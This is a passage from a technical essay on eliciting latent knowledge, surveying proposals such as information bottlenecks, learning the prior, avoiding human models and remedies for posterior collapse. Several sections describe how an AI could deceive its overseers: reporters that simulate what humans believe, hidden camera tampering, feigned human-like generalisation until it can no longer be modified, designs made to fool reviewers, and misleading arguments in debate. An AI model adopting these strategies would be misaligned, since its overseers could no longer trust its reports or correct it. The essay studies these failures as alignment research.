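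That seems plausible for ordinary footage, but the Alignment Research Center asked entrants to assume that the predictor represents features of reality that people could not come to understand within the available computing budget, even with AI assistants. A summary in human terms leaves those features out, so relying on one is likely to hurt prediction most in the hard cases that the design needs for training.

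Tightening the bottleneck may not favour honesty either. Some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state until it held enough information to answer a set of questions but not enough to reveal the footage. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that the shortest code might rely on human simulation. The compressor could compute which worlds a person would consider possible and use bits only to choose among them. This discards everything that means nothing to a person, so it takes fewer bits than any code that would help a direct translator. Done naively, it would require listing every possible world, and ARC expected a real compressor to translate directly in some places and simulate a person in others.

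Another group of proposals tried to make honesty reduce the amount of computation needed. The predictor would translate its state into human terms, pass it to a second AI that reasons in those terms, and use the result. In the organisers' counterexample, the predictor describes a fictitious room with a computer in the corner. The computer runs whatever calculation the predictor needs, and what happens next in the story depends on its output. The second AI then does useful computation for the predictor, even though the description has almost nothing to do with the real vault.

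### Noise that reveals its context

In the submission, the predictor receives no latent input besides the answers, and there is no rule about random noise. But video-generating models usually need noise to select among possible futures. Noise computed from a finished record can contain a lot of information about the case, whereas fresh noise contains none.

Christiano and colleagues use noise deliberately in one of their own proposals. The reporter receives the random numbers from which the predictor generates its hidden state, rather than the state itself, and training penalises the reporter for computing time. To recover a late step in the predictor's calculation, the reporter has to recompute the steps before it. An honest reporter can stop once it has computed what happened to the diamond, whereas a human simulator has to continue until it has computed what the camera showed.

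A model could generate a whole night in the vault from two random numbers between 0 and 1. The diamond is there if the first number is below 0.5, and the camera shows the truth if the second is below 0.9. Freshly drawn numbers carry no information about any real night. But if the camera showed a diamond last night and we look for numbers that reproduce this, either both must be below their thresholds or both must be above. Anyone who has the pair can run the model and recover what the camera showed, so the numbers now carry a full bit of information about it. The honest reporter needs only the first number, while the human simulator needs both.

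The SmartVault's predictor works differently. It takes the opening footage and the actions as given and uses noise only for the rest. Suppose it is given the glimpse and uses one random number to decide whether the diamond is there. If the glimpse showed a diamond, any number below 0.9 means "yes"; if it showed an empty pedestal, only a number below 0.1 does. So 0.5 means a diamond in the first case and no diamond in the second. If the model's probabilities are right, the number is independent of the glimpse, even when we choose the number to match the truth. The reporter therefore cannot recover the glimpse from the number and has to receive it separately. Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode accordingly gives the reporter the opening footage and the actions along with the noise.

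The pseudocode still has a gap. It draws fresh noise and passes it to the network that also receives the outcome. The outcome affects the code this network produces but not the noise, so a reporter that reruns the predictor with the same noise gets an imagined future instead of the real one. Conveying what happened would require solving for the noise that makes the *predictor* produce that code. If the predictor draws its code one Gaussian number at a time, this only requires subtracting the predicted mean from each number and dividing by the standard deviation.

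Noise obtained this way would make a question-and-answer bottleneck ineffective if it reached the predictor during training. In the example with one random number, the number and the glimpse together reveal whether the diamond is there. Replacing the number with a record of the camera's errors would do the same, so I(Y;Z|X) is again 0.469 bits.

The penalty on computing time also has a counterexample. The Alignment Research Center asked entrants to allow for cases in which a model can predict what a person will believe before it has computed the truth. If a plan begins by putting up a perfect screen, the reporter can predict at once that people will see a diamond, before it has computed whether the thief gets through the door. Even so, Christiano and colleagues list the noise-based penalty among the methods they would try in practice. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely,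 that better penalties of this kind could force a typical bad reporter to use direct translation internally.

### Later proposals

*ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* discusses the counterexample about the far side of the moon. It proposes a model that, while making a plan, writes notes about the future state of the world at each step. These notes should be harder to make up than isolated answers because each must follow from the one before, but every additional note also gives the model more text in which it could hide a code.

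Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, starts from the same difficulty, that the facts people want to ask about are often unobserved. He changes the training data instead of adding a bottleneck. His pipeline writes verified facts in one syntax and people's claims in another. A model trained on this data could then distinguish "the diamond is there" from "someone says the diamond is there", a distinction that a human simulator blurs. Bengio argues that such a model might withhold knowledge but would not lie, and he accepts that this is not a full solution. The approach also relies on the model generalising from facts people can verify to those they cannot.

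### What the predictor already knows

According to Krakovna and colleagues, the bottleneck restricts the model to human concepts when it makes predictions. But it restricts only what passes from the reporter to the predictor. To turn "the diamond is there" into footage, the predictor must already know a good deal, including English and how a diamond looks from the camera's position. The submission does not specify where this knowledge should come from or what its limits should be. It also does not include a term that discourages the predictor from learning the full distribution of the footage.

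This matters more if the predictor generates footage frame by frame and sees the earlier frames. Suppose there are 20 glimpses of the vault, each 90% reliable. Without any answers, a good predictor has a total loss of about 10.4 bits over the whole sequence. A truthful answer about the diamond reduces this by almost exactly 1 bit, and more than half of the reduction comes on the first glimpse. After that, the predictor can increasingly infer the diamond's state from the earlier frames, so it gains little by continuing to ask.

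Even a predictor that sees no footage does not always need an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues describe a plan that repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera. People can notice the memory accesses but do not understand what they mean. They would estimate a 2% chance that the diamond looks safe afterwards, whereas the AI's model predicts a 50% chance.

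In Krakovna and colleagues' design, the predictor could ask whether the plan repeatedly accesses that location. A human simulator would truthfully answer "yes", and a predictor that had learned the connection would raise its forecast from 2% to 50%. Its average loss on plans of this kind would fall from 2.84 bits to 1 bit. The question is short and sounds human, so neither the length penalty nor the second network would discourage it. The predictor infers entirely internally that the camera will fail, and the reporter never has to mention tampering.

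The rule that connects memory accesses to the camera looks just like background knowledge and, like the camera's 90% reliability, uses none of the bottleneck's capacity. To keep the rule out, designers would have to choose the predictor's background knowledge by a separate procedure, such as "learning the prior", and then prevent training on footage from adding to that knowledge.

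## Separating background knowledge from what is learned from data

The rule that repeated memory accesses corrupt the camera is stored in the predictor's parameters, where nobody can read it. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) had already described a procedure for writing such rules as text and having people judge them. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, calls it imitative generalisation.

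### Searching for background material

Christiano considers past cases with known answers, such as forecasts from the last few years, and new cases that people need answers to, such as questions about the coming years. Engineers would usually fit a network to the past cases and run it on the new ones. But many networks fit the past cases about equally well, and which one training produces depends on technical details, such as which parameters gradient descent reaches most easily. Those details act as the network's prior, the assumptions built into it before training. They have little to do with what a person would assume, so the network may treat new cases in ways that no person would.

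If there were only a few past cases, a person could study them all and then answer questions about a random sample of the new ones. A network could learn to imitate those answers and then answer the remaining questions. The person would generalize from the old cases to the new ones, so the network would only have to answer questions like those it was trained on.

Nobody can study billions of cases, so Christiano replaces the studying with a search for a text z of background material. People judge how plausible z is. They also judge, for one past case at a time, how probable the recorded answer y to the question x would be if everything in z were true. The search looks for the text that maximises

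log p(z) + Σ log p(y|x,z)

where the sum runs over the past cases. By Bayes' rule, this is the text that a person would consider most probable after studying every case, provided that the cases are independent of one another given z. The search needs far more judgements than people have time to make, so networks learn to imitate both kinds, and people keep supplying fresh examples as the search moves on to new texts. People then use the winning text to answer a sample of the new cases, and a final network imitates them on the rest.

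With the signs reversed, this is again the sum of distortion and rate, except that the whole dataset now shares one code. Christiano wants z to be able to express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for how fast a disease spreads. The first term then becomes a KL divergence, as the rate is.

In the vault example, a statement in z that the camera is right 90% of the time saves a person who knows nothing about the camera 0.32 bits a night on the second glimpse, as before. Over 100 nights that comes to 32 bits, so the search would include the statement even if people had thought it had only a one-in-four-billion chance of being true.

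Adding a fact about a single night to z does not improve the objective in the same way. People who know the camera's reliability give an 82% probability to the two glimpses agreeing. Adding the claim that the glimpses agreed on 3 March lowers the log-plausibility of z by 0.286 bits and raises the log-probability of that night's record by the same amount. If the glimpses disagreed, both changes are 2.474 bits. The objective therefore favours rules that hold across many cases over facts about one case, which is close to the distinction between background knowledge and learned world modelling. But this depends on people being consistent. If they found the claim about 3 March 95% plausible when reading it in z, but would have given it only 82% when predicting that night's record, the search would fill z with such facts.

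The background knowledge would also include the rule about memory accesses. The rule saves an average of 1.84 bits on each plan it applies to, so about six such plans would be enough even if people initially gave it odds of one in a thousand. Unlike in the bottleneck design, people would have read the rule. Someone who accepts it can say that the camera will probably fail and that reassuring footage from such a plan is weak evidence.

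### Huskies on grass

Barnes illustrates the procedure with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but not what every breed looks like. All the huskies in their labelled photographs happen to be on snow, but some huskies in the photographs they want to label are on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photographs equally well. Under the first, a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Under the second, a photograph shows a husky if its bottom half is mostly white. A network might well learn the second rule, but people find the first far more plausible, even if they have never seen a husky.

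Suppose the labellers find the description of the dog more plausible than the rule based on snow by 10 bits, a factor of about a thousand. More photographs of huskies on snow would not change that gap, because both rules predict them equally well. The search would therefore choose the description of the dog, the labellers would use it to recognise huskies on grass, and the final network would learn from their labels.

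A few huskies on grass in the first set would have made people's prior much less important. If someone who follows the description gives the label "husky" a probability of 99% and someone who follows the white-pixel rule gives it 1%, each such photograph provides 6.6 bits of evidence against the white-pixel rule. Two of them would outweigh a 10-bit prior preference for that rule. The prior matters most where the data cannot distinguish between the rules, as with tampering that no later footage reveals.

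Words may not convey this kind of knowledge well. Barnes notes that showing someone examples of a breed is probably a much easier way to teach it than describing it, and suggests adding diagrams to z.

### What keeps the facts out of the network

In the discussion of *Learning the prior*, Charlie Steiner asked what distinguishes z from the network that uses it to predict answers. If that network learned facts about the world, it could predict well without z, which would be a form of posterior collapse. Designers could penalise the network for predicting well when given a random text, but it would then have an incentive to recognise random texts and "play dead". Steiner saw no clear boundary between understanding natural language and modelling the world.

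Christiano replied that the network gains nothing from such facts, because it trains on what a person would say given z, and the recorded answers are used only in the search for z. Suppose z wrongly states that the camera is right only half the time. A person who accepts this would give the second glimpse a probability of 50%. If the network had learned the true figure and answered 82%, its loss against that person's probabilities would be 0.38 bits higher than if it had answered 50%.

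This answers Steiner's question without requiring anyone to define background knowledge. The network may use any knowledge that the people it imitates have, including English and what a dog is, and everything else has to come through z. The bottleneck design lacks this protection because its predictor trains directly on the footage.

The protection holds only on average, however. Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a network that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. If it gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) per question, it has about a 90% chance of giving none during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that his method bounds only average quality and that rare failures need other remedies. Without the method, he argued, designers would not even know which answers were good. He also expected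 an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool it.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a more general objection from Rohin Shah, that the procedure gives a system an incentive to generalise as humans do but does not guarantee that it will. A system that wanted power might imitate people's answers only while that served its purpose. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that new cases never really come from the same distribution as the sample people labelled, because time passes between the two, and a model might be able to tell when nobody can modify it any longer.

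### When the background outgrows its readers

A few pages of text cannot hold everything that a large network learns from billions of examples. If developers had to give up that knowledge, many would presumably use the ordinary network instead. Christiano therefore imagined z as something like a library, too large for anyone to read or even write out. Another model would produce any part of it on request and explain complicated ideas in terms of slightly simpler ones until a person could follow. AI systems would also help people by breaking the questions into parts or debating the answers.

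Barnes considered making z a neural network with notes about what its parts do, such as which neuron detects dogs' ears and which detects huskies. This would spare people the parts of the task that are hard to put into words. A blind labeller, for example, would need an enormous text to find edges in an image pixel by pixel, but could easily use the outputs of circuits that detect fluffy coats and floppy ears.

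The notes have to be true, but false notes can also fit the past cases. A note that labels the snow detector as a husky detector fits photographs of huskies on snow just as well as a correct note does, so the plausibility term has to rule it out. Someone could reject the note after seeing that the supposed husky detector took no input from ears, tail or coat, but only if they understood the network well enough to check.

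About a year after his original post, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from the idea of a huge library. A trained network's parameters are a compressed version of what it learned from the data, and z only has to compete with those parameters. He therefore expected z to be about the same size and thought it would have to reflect the structure of the "unaligned" network that ordinary training would produce. His main reservation was that this seemed very hard, and perhaps "just a reframing of the original problem". Geoffrey Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior*, goes further. He thinks z will likely be the network's weights, with no separate list of statements until someone asks for one.

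At that point z is barely distinct from the predictor. People were supposed to control what the system learned by reading and judging z. If z is a set of weights, they first have to find out what the weights represent, which is the problem that reporters were meant to solve. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal may turn into Chris Olah's "microscope AI", in which researchers train a network in the ordinary way, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves instead of running the network. Barnes had already compared her procedure with microscope AI. Hers searches directly among representations that people can understand, whereas microscope AI tries to extract one from a trained network.

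### Scoring a thousand statements at once

The search also needs a probability for z as a whole, which is hard to obtain even if people understand every statement in z. If z contains 1,000 independent statements that are each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If even one statement is certainly false, that probability is zero.

A low score is not a problem in itself, since the search only compares texts. Christiano suggests that people might find it easier to say how much more plausible one text is than another. However, the score depends on how the statements are related. If the thousand statements were paraphrases of one another, their joint probability would be close to 99%. Treating them as independent would penalize z by an extra 14.5 bits for repetition.

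Irving gives a smaller example with five sentences. Four are paraphrases of the claim that a husky is a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, and the fifth is the claim that tomatoes are usually red. If each has a probability of 90%, any selection of the husky sentences also has a joint probability of about 90%, and adding the tomato sentence lowers it to about 81%. Multiplying all five probabilities would give 59%.

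Paraphrases are easy to spot in a list of five statements, but a network that generates statements can usually produce a series that leads from huskies to tomatoes in small steps. Each statement is closely related to its neighbours and almost independent of those far away. Nobody could divide such a series cleanly into groups, and each statement may depend on a great many others. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites experiments by Bowman and colleagues, who generated such series with a language model. Most of the intermediate sentences were grammatical, but a sentence saying that someone can't do something sometimes came right next to one saying that they can, and a z that contained both would have zero probability.

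People deal with large sets of claims by considering a few at a time, so Irving asks whether the probability of z could be computed from the probabilities of small groups of statements. The simplest version uses only pairs, and it fails for one roll of a four-sided die. Each claim in the table narrows the result to one of two numbers.

| Three claims about the roll | Each claim | Each pair | All three |
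|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The first three claims are all true if the roll is 1, but no roll makes the second three all true. Yet each claim and each pair of claims has the same probability in both sets, so these probabilities can't distinguish the sets. Assuming independence would give each set a joint probability of 1/8, which is wrong for both. The example comes from *Notes on Learning the Prior*, which points out that a dishonest AI debater could cite the pairs as evidence that three incompatible claims have a joint probability of 1/4. Larger groups of claims have similar counterexamples.

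Shah thought that a debate between two AI systems might still find the right score. One system might say that z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other might answer that the second figure should be 10⁻¹¹. They would keep halving the part they disagreed about until they reached a single sentence. The probability of that sentence still depends on all the rest of z, so a person could not judge it immediately, but Shah expected further debate, with quotations from z, to settle it. Irving replied that neither he nor Shah knew what such a debate would look like, and took this as evidence that a workable version might not exist.

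The whole-text score would be valuable if people could compute it, because it can expose contradictions that never appear within a single conversation. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who claims that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. A system could recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another without either person noticing the conflict. A procedure that scored everything the system would assert would have to take that conflict into account.

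Irving also thinks an approximate score might be good enough. Computers round their numbers, but mathematicians can prove limits on the error of certain calculations, and no adversary, however intelligent, can find an input whose error exceeds such a limit. A score based on small groups of statements might allow a similar safety margin if researchers understood how it fails, but nobody has classified those failures in the way this would require. In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving says the alternative is a solution to eliciting latent knowledge that restricts the model to acting on what people can interpret.

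### Withholding knowledge about people

Learning the prior uses human judgement at every step. By contrast, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue for more work on systems that contain no model of people. They use "human model" to mean any model of how people think, behave or evaluate things, such as a network that predicts whether people will approve of an outcome.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument concerns independent audits. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and people review the design before anyone builds it. If the system knows about transport but not about the reviewers, it can impress them mainly by producing a good design. But if it also models the reviewers, it can produce a design that only looks good, which may be easier. They compare this with a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

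The effect can be large. Suppose half the designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. An approved design is then good 90% of the time, and the review provides 0.531 bits of information about whether a design is good, as much as the vault's camera provides. If the system learns to make 90% of its bad designs pass, an approved design is good only half the time and the review provides no information. Even when a system avoids human models, developers who keep modifying it until its designs pass review are also selecting for designs that fool them, although Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker.

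Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programming error reversed the sign of an objective, the result would probably be worse for an objective about human preferences than for one about solving puzzles. A model of what people want is also close to a model of how to manipulate them, and a system designed to promote people's values gives others a reason to threaten those values. More speculatively, a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that models people might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models raise this last risk only slightly.

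Avoiding human models has considerable drawbacks, as its proponents acknowledge. A transit system is for people, so even stating the task of designing one reveals something about them. More abstract problems still reveal a little about whoever chose them. A system without human models might be able to prove theorems or manufacture materials with atomic precision, but it couldn't work out which uses of those abilities would be useful, so people would have to specify every task without its help. One reader objected that methods seem to manage without human models only because their proponents argue for safety and leave usefulness aside.

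Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should either model people very well or not at all, and should probably decide early. They expect a system trained in an artificially generated virtual world to be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. People wrote the training data for language models, so designers can realistically do no more than filter out part of it.

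### Hiding people from a reporter

In 2021, Christiano considered withholding information about people from a system to discourage its reporter from becoming a human simulator. A reporter can easily become one if the system already contains a model of people that it can reuse to answer questions. Direct translation might be the easier solution if the system knew nothing about people.

He doubted that designers could keep the system ignorant enough. Buildings, tools and other artefacts show something about how their makers think and which concepts they find natural. A reporter that predicts people's answers can use these clues, while one that translates honestly may have no use for them. Even a partial leak of this information could therefore lead training to produce the wrong reporter, or something in between.

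The training questions also carry information, because each labelled example shows what people conclude from what they observe. In the vault example, the labels alone could teach a reporter to say "yes" whenever the footage shows a diamond, which would make it a human simulator. Designers cannot remove this information without removing the labels, which the reporter needs to learn the language of its answers.

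The information penalties described earlier cannot easily enforce such ignorance either. Human nature is the same throughout the training data, so the mutual information between the model and human nature is zero even if the model contains a perfect description of it. To measure what the model had learned, engineers would have to repeat the training in worlds where people were different. An adversary trained to extract facts about people from the model has a related weakness. If it can learn those facts by itself, its success does not show that the model contains them. Engineers could restrict the adversary's training to prevent this, but the model may then be able to encode the facts in a form the adversary cannot extract.

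Christiano objected more broadly that the method relies on withholding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable model. He preferred approaches that would work even if the model understood both people and its own training. But he accepted that hiding information about people defeats his specific arguments for why honest reporting is hard to train, and said he might return to the idea if other approaches failed. He was more hopeful about making the training process itself hard to predict by including other learning systems in it, which could become more complex as the model did. He compared this to keeping a cryptographic key secret instead of hiding how the code works.

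## Experiments in which models ignore their latent inputs

Charlie Steiner worried that a network might learn enough about the world to do without its background text. Researchers had already seen this problem on a smaller scale in text and image models, which often learned to ignore the latent input they were given. The researchers measured both the loss and the rate, so we can compare the explanations of posterior collapse with their results.

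### A sentence model that stopped using its code

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) tried to learn a code that captured properties of a whole sentence, such as its topic and style. They used two LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word and keep a running summary. The encoder turned each sentence into a code with a Gaussian prior, and the decoder predicted each word from the code and the words before it. In nearly every run, the encoder learned to output the prior for every sentence, so the rate fell to zero and the decoder became an ordinary language model.

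Bowman and colleagues thought the decoder learns to ignore the code early in training, because an LSTM is sensitive to small disturbances and a randomly drawn code disturbs it. The decoder relies on the preceding words instead. Almost no gradient then reaches the encoder through the decoder, so the encoder cannot learn to produce useful codes.

The experiments combined two remedies. The first gradually raised the weight on the rate from 0 to 1, so the rate was not penalized at first. The rate rose sharply, fell as the penalty grew, and then slowly rose again. The second hid a random fraction of the preceding words from the decoder. In the extreme case, the decoder received no preceding words, only the number it had produced so far.

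On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, an ordinary language model had a test loss of 100 nats per sentence. With both remedies, the model with a code had a loss of at most 101 nats, of which 2 were rate, so the code reduced the distortion by 1 nat but added 2 nats of rate. When the decoders received no words, the loss was 135 nats without a code and at most 125 with one, including a rate of 15. The code then reduced the distortion by 25 nats and added only 15 nats of rate. As in the vault, where a report is more useful to a predictor that cannot read the camera, the code helped more when the decoder had less information. However, 125 nats is still much worse than 100, so hiding all the words made the code useful only by making the model worse.

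A collapsed code also cannot control the model's output. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) tested a similar model without the gradual penalty and found that different codes produced nearly identical sentences.

### Why training ends in collapse

Chen and colleagues concluded from the bits-back argument that a sufficiently flexible decoder does not need a code, and *InfoVAE* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2019) gives a shorter proof. But real decoders are imperfect, so a solution that uses the code may be better, and training may still fail to find it. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019) looked for such a case in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*. They generated 20,000 short sequences from a known latent variable and trained a model whose code was a single number. For 500 held-out sequences, they compared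 the encoder's average code with the average given by Bayes' rule for the current decoder.

For each sequence, the encoder's average code and the average implied by Bayes' rule both started near zero. The decoder soon began to depend on the code, so the averages implied by Bayes' rule spread out, but the encoder kept giving every sequence about the same code. This mismatch raises the loss. The encoder could have removed it by learning to match those averages, but instead the decoder stopped depending on the code.

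He and colleagues therefore updated the encoder many times, typically 30 to 100, before each update of the decoder. They returned to ordinary training once the estimated information in the code stopped rising, usually within five passes through the data. The table gives their results for texts from Yahoo, in nats per text. The figures for the convolutional decoder, which receives less of the preceding text, come from an earlier study by Yang and colleagues.

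| Model or training method | Loss | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 328.0 | none |
| Standard training | 329.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradually increasing penalty | 328.6 | 0.0 |
| Rate weighted by 0.4 | 328.7 | 6.3 |
| Rate weighted by 0.2 | 332.2 | 19.1 |
| Convolutional decoder | at most 332.1 | 10.0 |
| Extra encoder updates | 328.2 | 5.6 |
| Extra encoder updates and gradual penalty | 326.7 | 5.7 |

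The most informative comparison is between standard training and training with extra encoder updates. With the same networks and objective, the extra updates raise the rate from 0 to 5.6 nats and lower the loss by 0.8 nats. Standard training had therefore failed to find a better solution that used the code. But even the best result improves on a language model without a code by only 1.3 nats, or 0.4%.

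The extra updates made training two to four times slower. *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) accepts the lagging-encoder explanation but rejects the extra updates as too slow.

Collapse also occurs when the encoder is exact, so a lagging encoder cannot be the whole explanation. In *Don't Blame the ELBO!*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) studied a linear model simple enough to solve, in which the data are a weighted sum of the code's dimensions plus Gaussian noise. They proved that, in this model, D + R has no local optima beyond those of the true likelihood. Any local optimum in which part of the code has collapsed therefore comes from the likelihood itself, not from the rate penalty in D + R, which many researchers had blamed.

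The assumed amount of noise determines which dimensions of the code carry information. If the variance of the data along some direction is four times the noise variance, the best code uses 1 bit for that direction. If it is less than the noise variance, the best code uses no bits, because the model can treat the variation as noise. Assuming too much noise therefore has the same effect as setting too large a penalty on information.

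Lucas and colleagues then trained deep networks with 200 code dimensions on images of handwritten digits. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its rate was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. With the noise variance fixed at 10, 90% of the dimensions collapsed and the total rate was 29 nats. With the variance fixed at 1, 27% collapsed and the rate was 125 nats. At 0.01, none collapsed and the rate was 696 nats.

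Letting training adjust the noise variance removes the bad optima in the linear model, but it helped less in the deep networks. Runs that started with a variance of 10 ended with 74% of their dimensions collapsed, while runs that started at 0.001 ended with 27%, although training brought the variance to between 1.2 and 1.3 in both cases. The lowest loss, 1,011 nats, came from starting at 1, which left 48% of the dimensions collapsed. Starting at 0.001 left fewer dimensions collapsed but modeled the data less well, with a loss of 1,039 nats.

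In *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023) use Bayes' rule to show that observing the data leaves the probabilities of the codes unchanged exactly when p(y|z) is the same for every code. Statisticians call a latent variable that meets this condition non-identifiable.

Wang and colleagues give an example with two well-separated clusters of data and a code with two values. One solution assigns a cluster to each value, and another has the decoder produce the full mixture of both clusters whichever value it receives. Both fit the data equally well, but the code carries information about the data only in the first. Wang and colleagues also replaced the encoder in the linear model with a sampling method that draws codes from nearly the exact posterior. As they increased the noise, the posterior approached the prior, and at a standard deviation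 of 1.5 it had collapsed. Because this method has no encoder, a lagging encoder could not have caused the collapse.

The theorem nearly restates the definition of collapse, and it does not predict which of two equally good solutions training will find. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not cover cases where the encoder has collapsed but the exact distribution of codes has not, which He and colleagues observed midway through training. I therefore think these explanations are largely compatible. The likelihood determines whether a solution that ignores the code is good enough for training to settle on, and a slow encoder makes training more likely to reach that solution.

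### What the remedies constrain

Hiding words from the decoder or limiting its context removes information that the code can then supply. The other remedies leave the decoder's input unchanged and alter the penalty on the code, the form of the code, or the form of the decoder.

Gradually increasing the penalty on the rate weakens it only temporarily. This failed to prevent collapse on Yahoo, and Lucas and colleagues found that codes typically collapsed again once the penalty reached full strength. Permanently reducing the penalty works more reliably but can make the model worse. With the rate weighted by 0.2, the Yahoo model had a rate of 19.1 nats, but its loss was 4.2 nats higher than that of a language model without a code.

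He and colleagues explain this by splitting the rate into two parts:

R = I(Y;Z) + KL(q(z) ‖ m(z))

where q(z) is the encoder's overall distribution of codes and m(z) is the prior. The second part measures how far the codes used in training differ from those the model will draw later. By their estimate, only 3.3 of the 19.1 nats were information about the text. That estimate may be too low. On images of handwritten characters, it stayed at about 3.9 nats while the rate varied from 25 to 70, which suggests that the estimator had reached a ceiling.

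The allowance described earlier is called the free-bits method, and designers usually apply it to each dimension of the code separately. Lucas and colleagues cite reports that this can make training less stable.

Razavi, van den Oord and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Posterior Collapse with delta-VAEs*, instead guarantee a minimum rate by choosing the encoder and the prior from families of distributions that can never coincide. The simplest case uses Gaussians with different fixed variances. If the prior has variance 1 and the encoder has variance 1/4, the rate of each dimension is at least 0.459 bits.

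An encoder that produces the same distribution for every input has this minimum rate but conveys no information. The minimum does, however, reduce the additional rate needed to convey information. If the encoder shifts its mean from input to input so that the codes as a whole match the prior, it conveys 1 bit at a rate of 1 bit, which is only 0.541 bits above the minimum of 0.459. Xu and Durrett went further and fixed the encoder's spread in a family of distributions for which the rate is constant, so the penalty no longer influences training.

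Zhao and colleagues reward the information itself. In the notation used here, their loss is

D + (1 − α) R + (α + λ − 1) KL(q(z) ‖ m(z))

and they recommend α = 1 for complex decoders. This removes the charge for telling the decoder about a particular case and leaves a charge only if the codes as a whole do not match the prior. The last term also addresses a failure in the opposite direction from collapse. In an example with just two data points, standard training pushed their codes far apart, away from the region where the prior would later draw them. A large λ kept the codes where they belonged.

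In the vault, exact reports of whether the diamond is present match a 50/50 prior, so with α = 1 they incur no penalty and the predictor can copy its answer from them, just as it could with a free bit. The objective prevents collapse but favours a predictor that doesn't need the camera.

Wang and colleagues constrain the decoder instead, so that different codes always give different probabilities. On a subset of the Yahoo texts, this gave a rate of 7.2 nats and a loss of 519.5, while standard training gave a rate of zero and a loss of 519.7. Extra encoder updates gave a slightly lower loss, 518.6, but a rate of only 1.6, well below the 5.6 that He and colleagues had reported. The data and encoders differed, so this is not a clean replication, but it suggests that the benefit of extra updates is sensitive to the setup. The computation needed to train the constrained decoder can grow with the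 square of the number of parameters. Its guarantee is also weak in principle, since a decoder whose probabilities change by one part in a million satisfies it.

### The Free Transformer

These models were small recurrent and convolutional networks. In *The Free Transformer*, Fleuret (2025) added latent inputs to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and trained versions with up to 8 billion parameters.

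An ordinary language model makes no random choices except the words themselves. When it generates a film review, nothing fixes beforehand whether the review will be positive, so the model has to infer this from the words so far. Fleuret's simplest example is a hidden coin toss followed by a series of unreliable reports of the result, which has the same structure as the vault with repeated glimpses. The model has to keep a running count of the reports unless it has a code, which can set the result at the start and let the model predict every report from it. The code adds as much to the total loss as it removes, so an ideal predictor gains nothing, but the calculation becomes simpler and a few misleading words are less likely to cause errors.

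The Free Transformer receives 16 random bits with every token (a word or piece of a word), halfway through the network. During training, an encoder sets these bits. The encoder reuses the first half of the network and adds one layer that has access to the entire text, including the tokens the model has yet to predict. To discourage the encoder from copying tokens one by one, Fleuret gives this layer the same learned query at every position. The extra layer adds 3 to 4% to the computation.

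Each token has its own allowance of free bits, and the training loss charges only for the rate above it.

Fleuret first varied the allowance on artificial text. Each sequence began as 64 underscores, and a block of eight at a random position was replaced with a single repeated capital letter. Each character then had a 1 in 16 chance of being replaced with an exclamation mark. The prompt told the model which letter to use. Describing the position of the block takes 5.8 bits, and describing the exclamation marks takes about 21.6. To find out what the codes contained, Fleuret generated several sequences from the same code and looked at what they had in common.

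| Allowance per token | Allowance per sequence | What the code contained |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | about 1 bit | almost nothing |
| 1/8 bit | about 8 bits | the position of the block |
| 1 bit | about 64 bits | the position and the exclamation marks |
| 8 bits | about 512 bits | the whole sequence |

The first two results match the arithmetic well. One bit is too little for the position, and eight bits are enough for the position but not for the exclamation marks. The output was still correct with 64 bits, which is already more than a complete description needs, but at 8 bits per token the model scattered the letter in small groups instead of producing one block. One possible reason is that the encoder coordinates the codes of a sequence, whereas in use the model draws each code independently. If every code specifies its own character, independent codes will not combine into a block.

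Fleuret then trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters on 47 billion tokens and with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. After these runs, he chose an allowance of half a bit and trained the larger model on 1 trillion tokens. The table gives its scores in per cent. The averages cover the last third of training, when scores still fluctuated.

| Benchmark | Standard, final | Half a bit, final | Standard, average | Half a bit, average |
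|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 26.8 | 29.9 | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 42.8 | 44.0 | 39.6 | 42.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 29.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.2 | 62.3 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.7 | 74.8 | 68.9 | 73.3 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 72.1 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 |
| RACE, high school (reading) | 47.3 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 46.0 |

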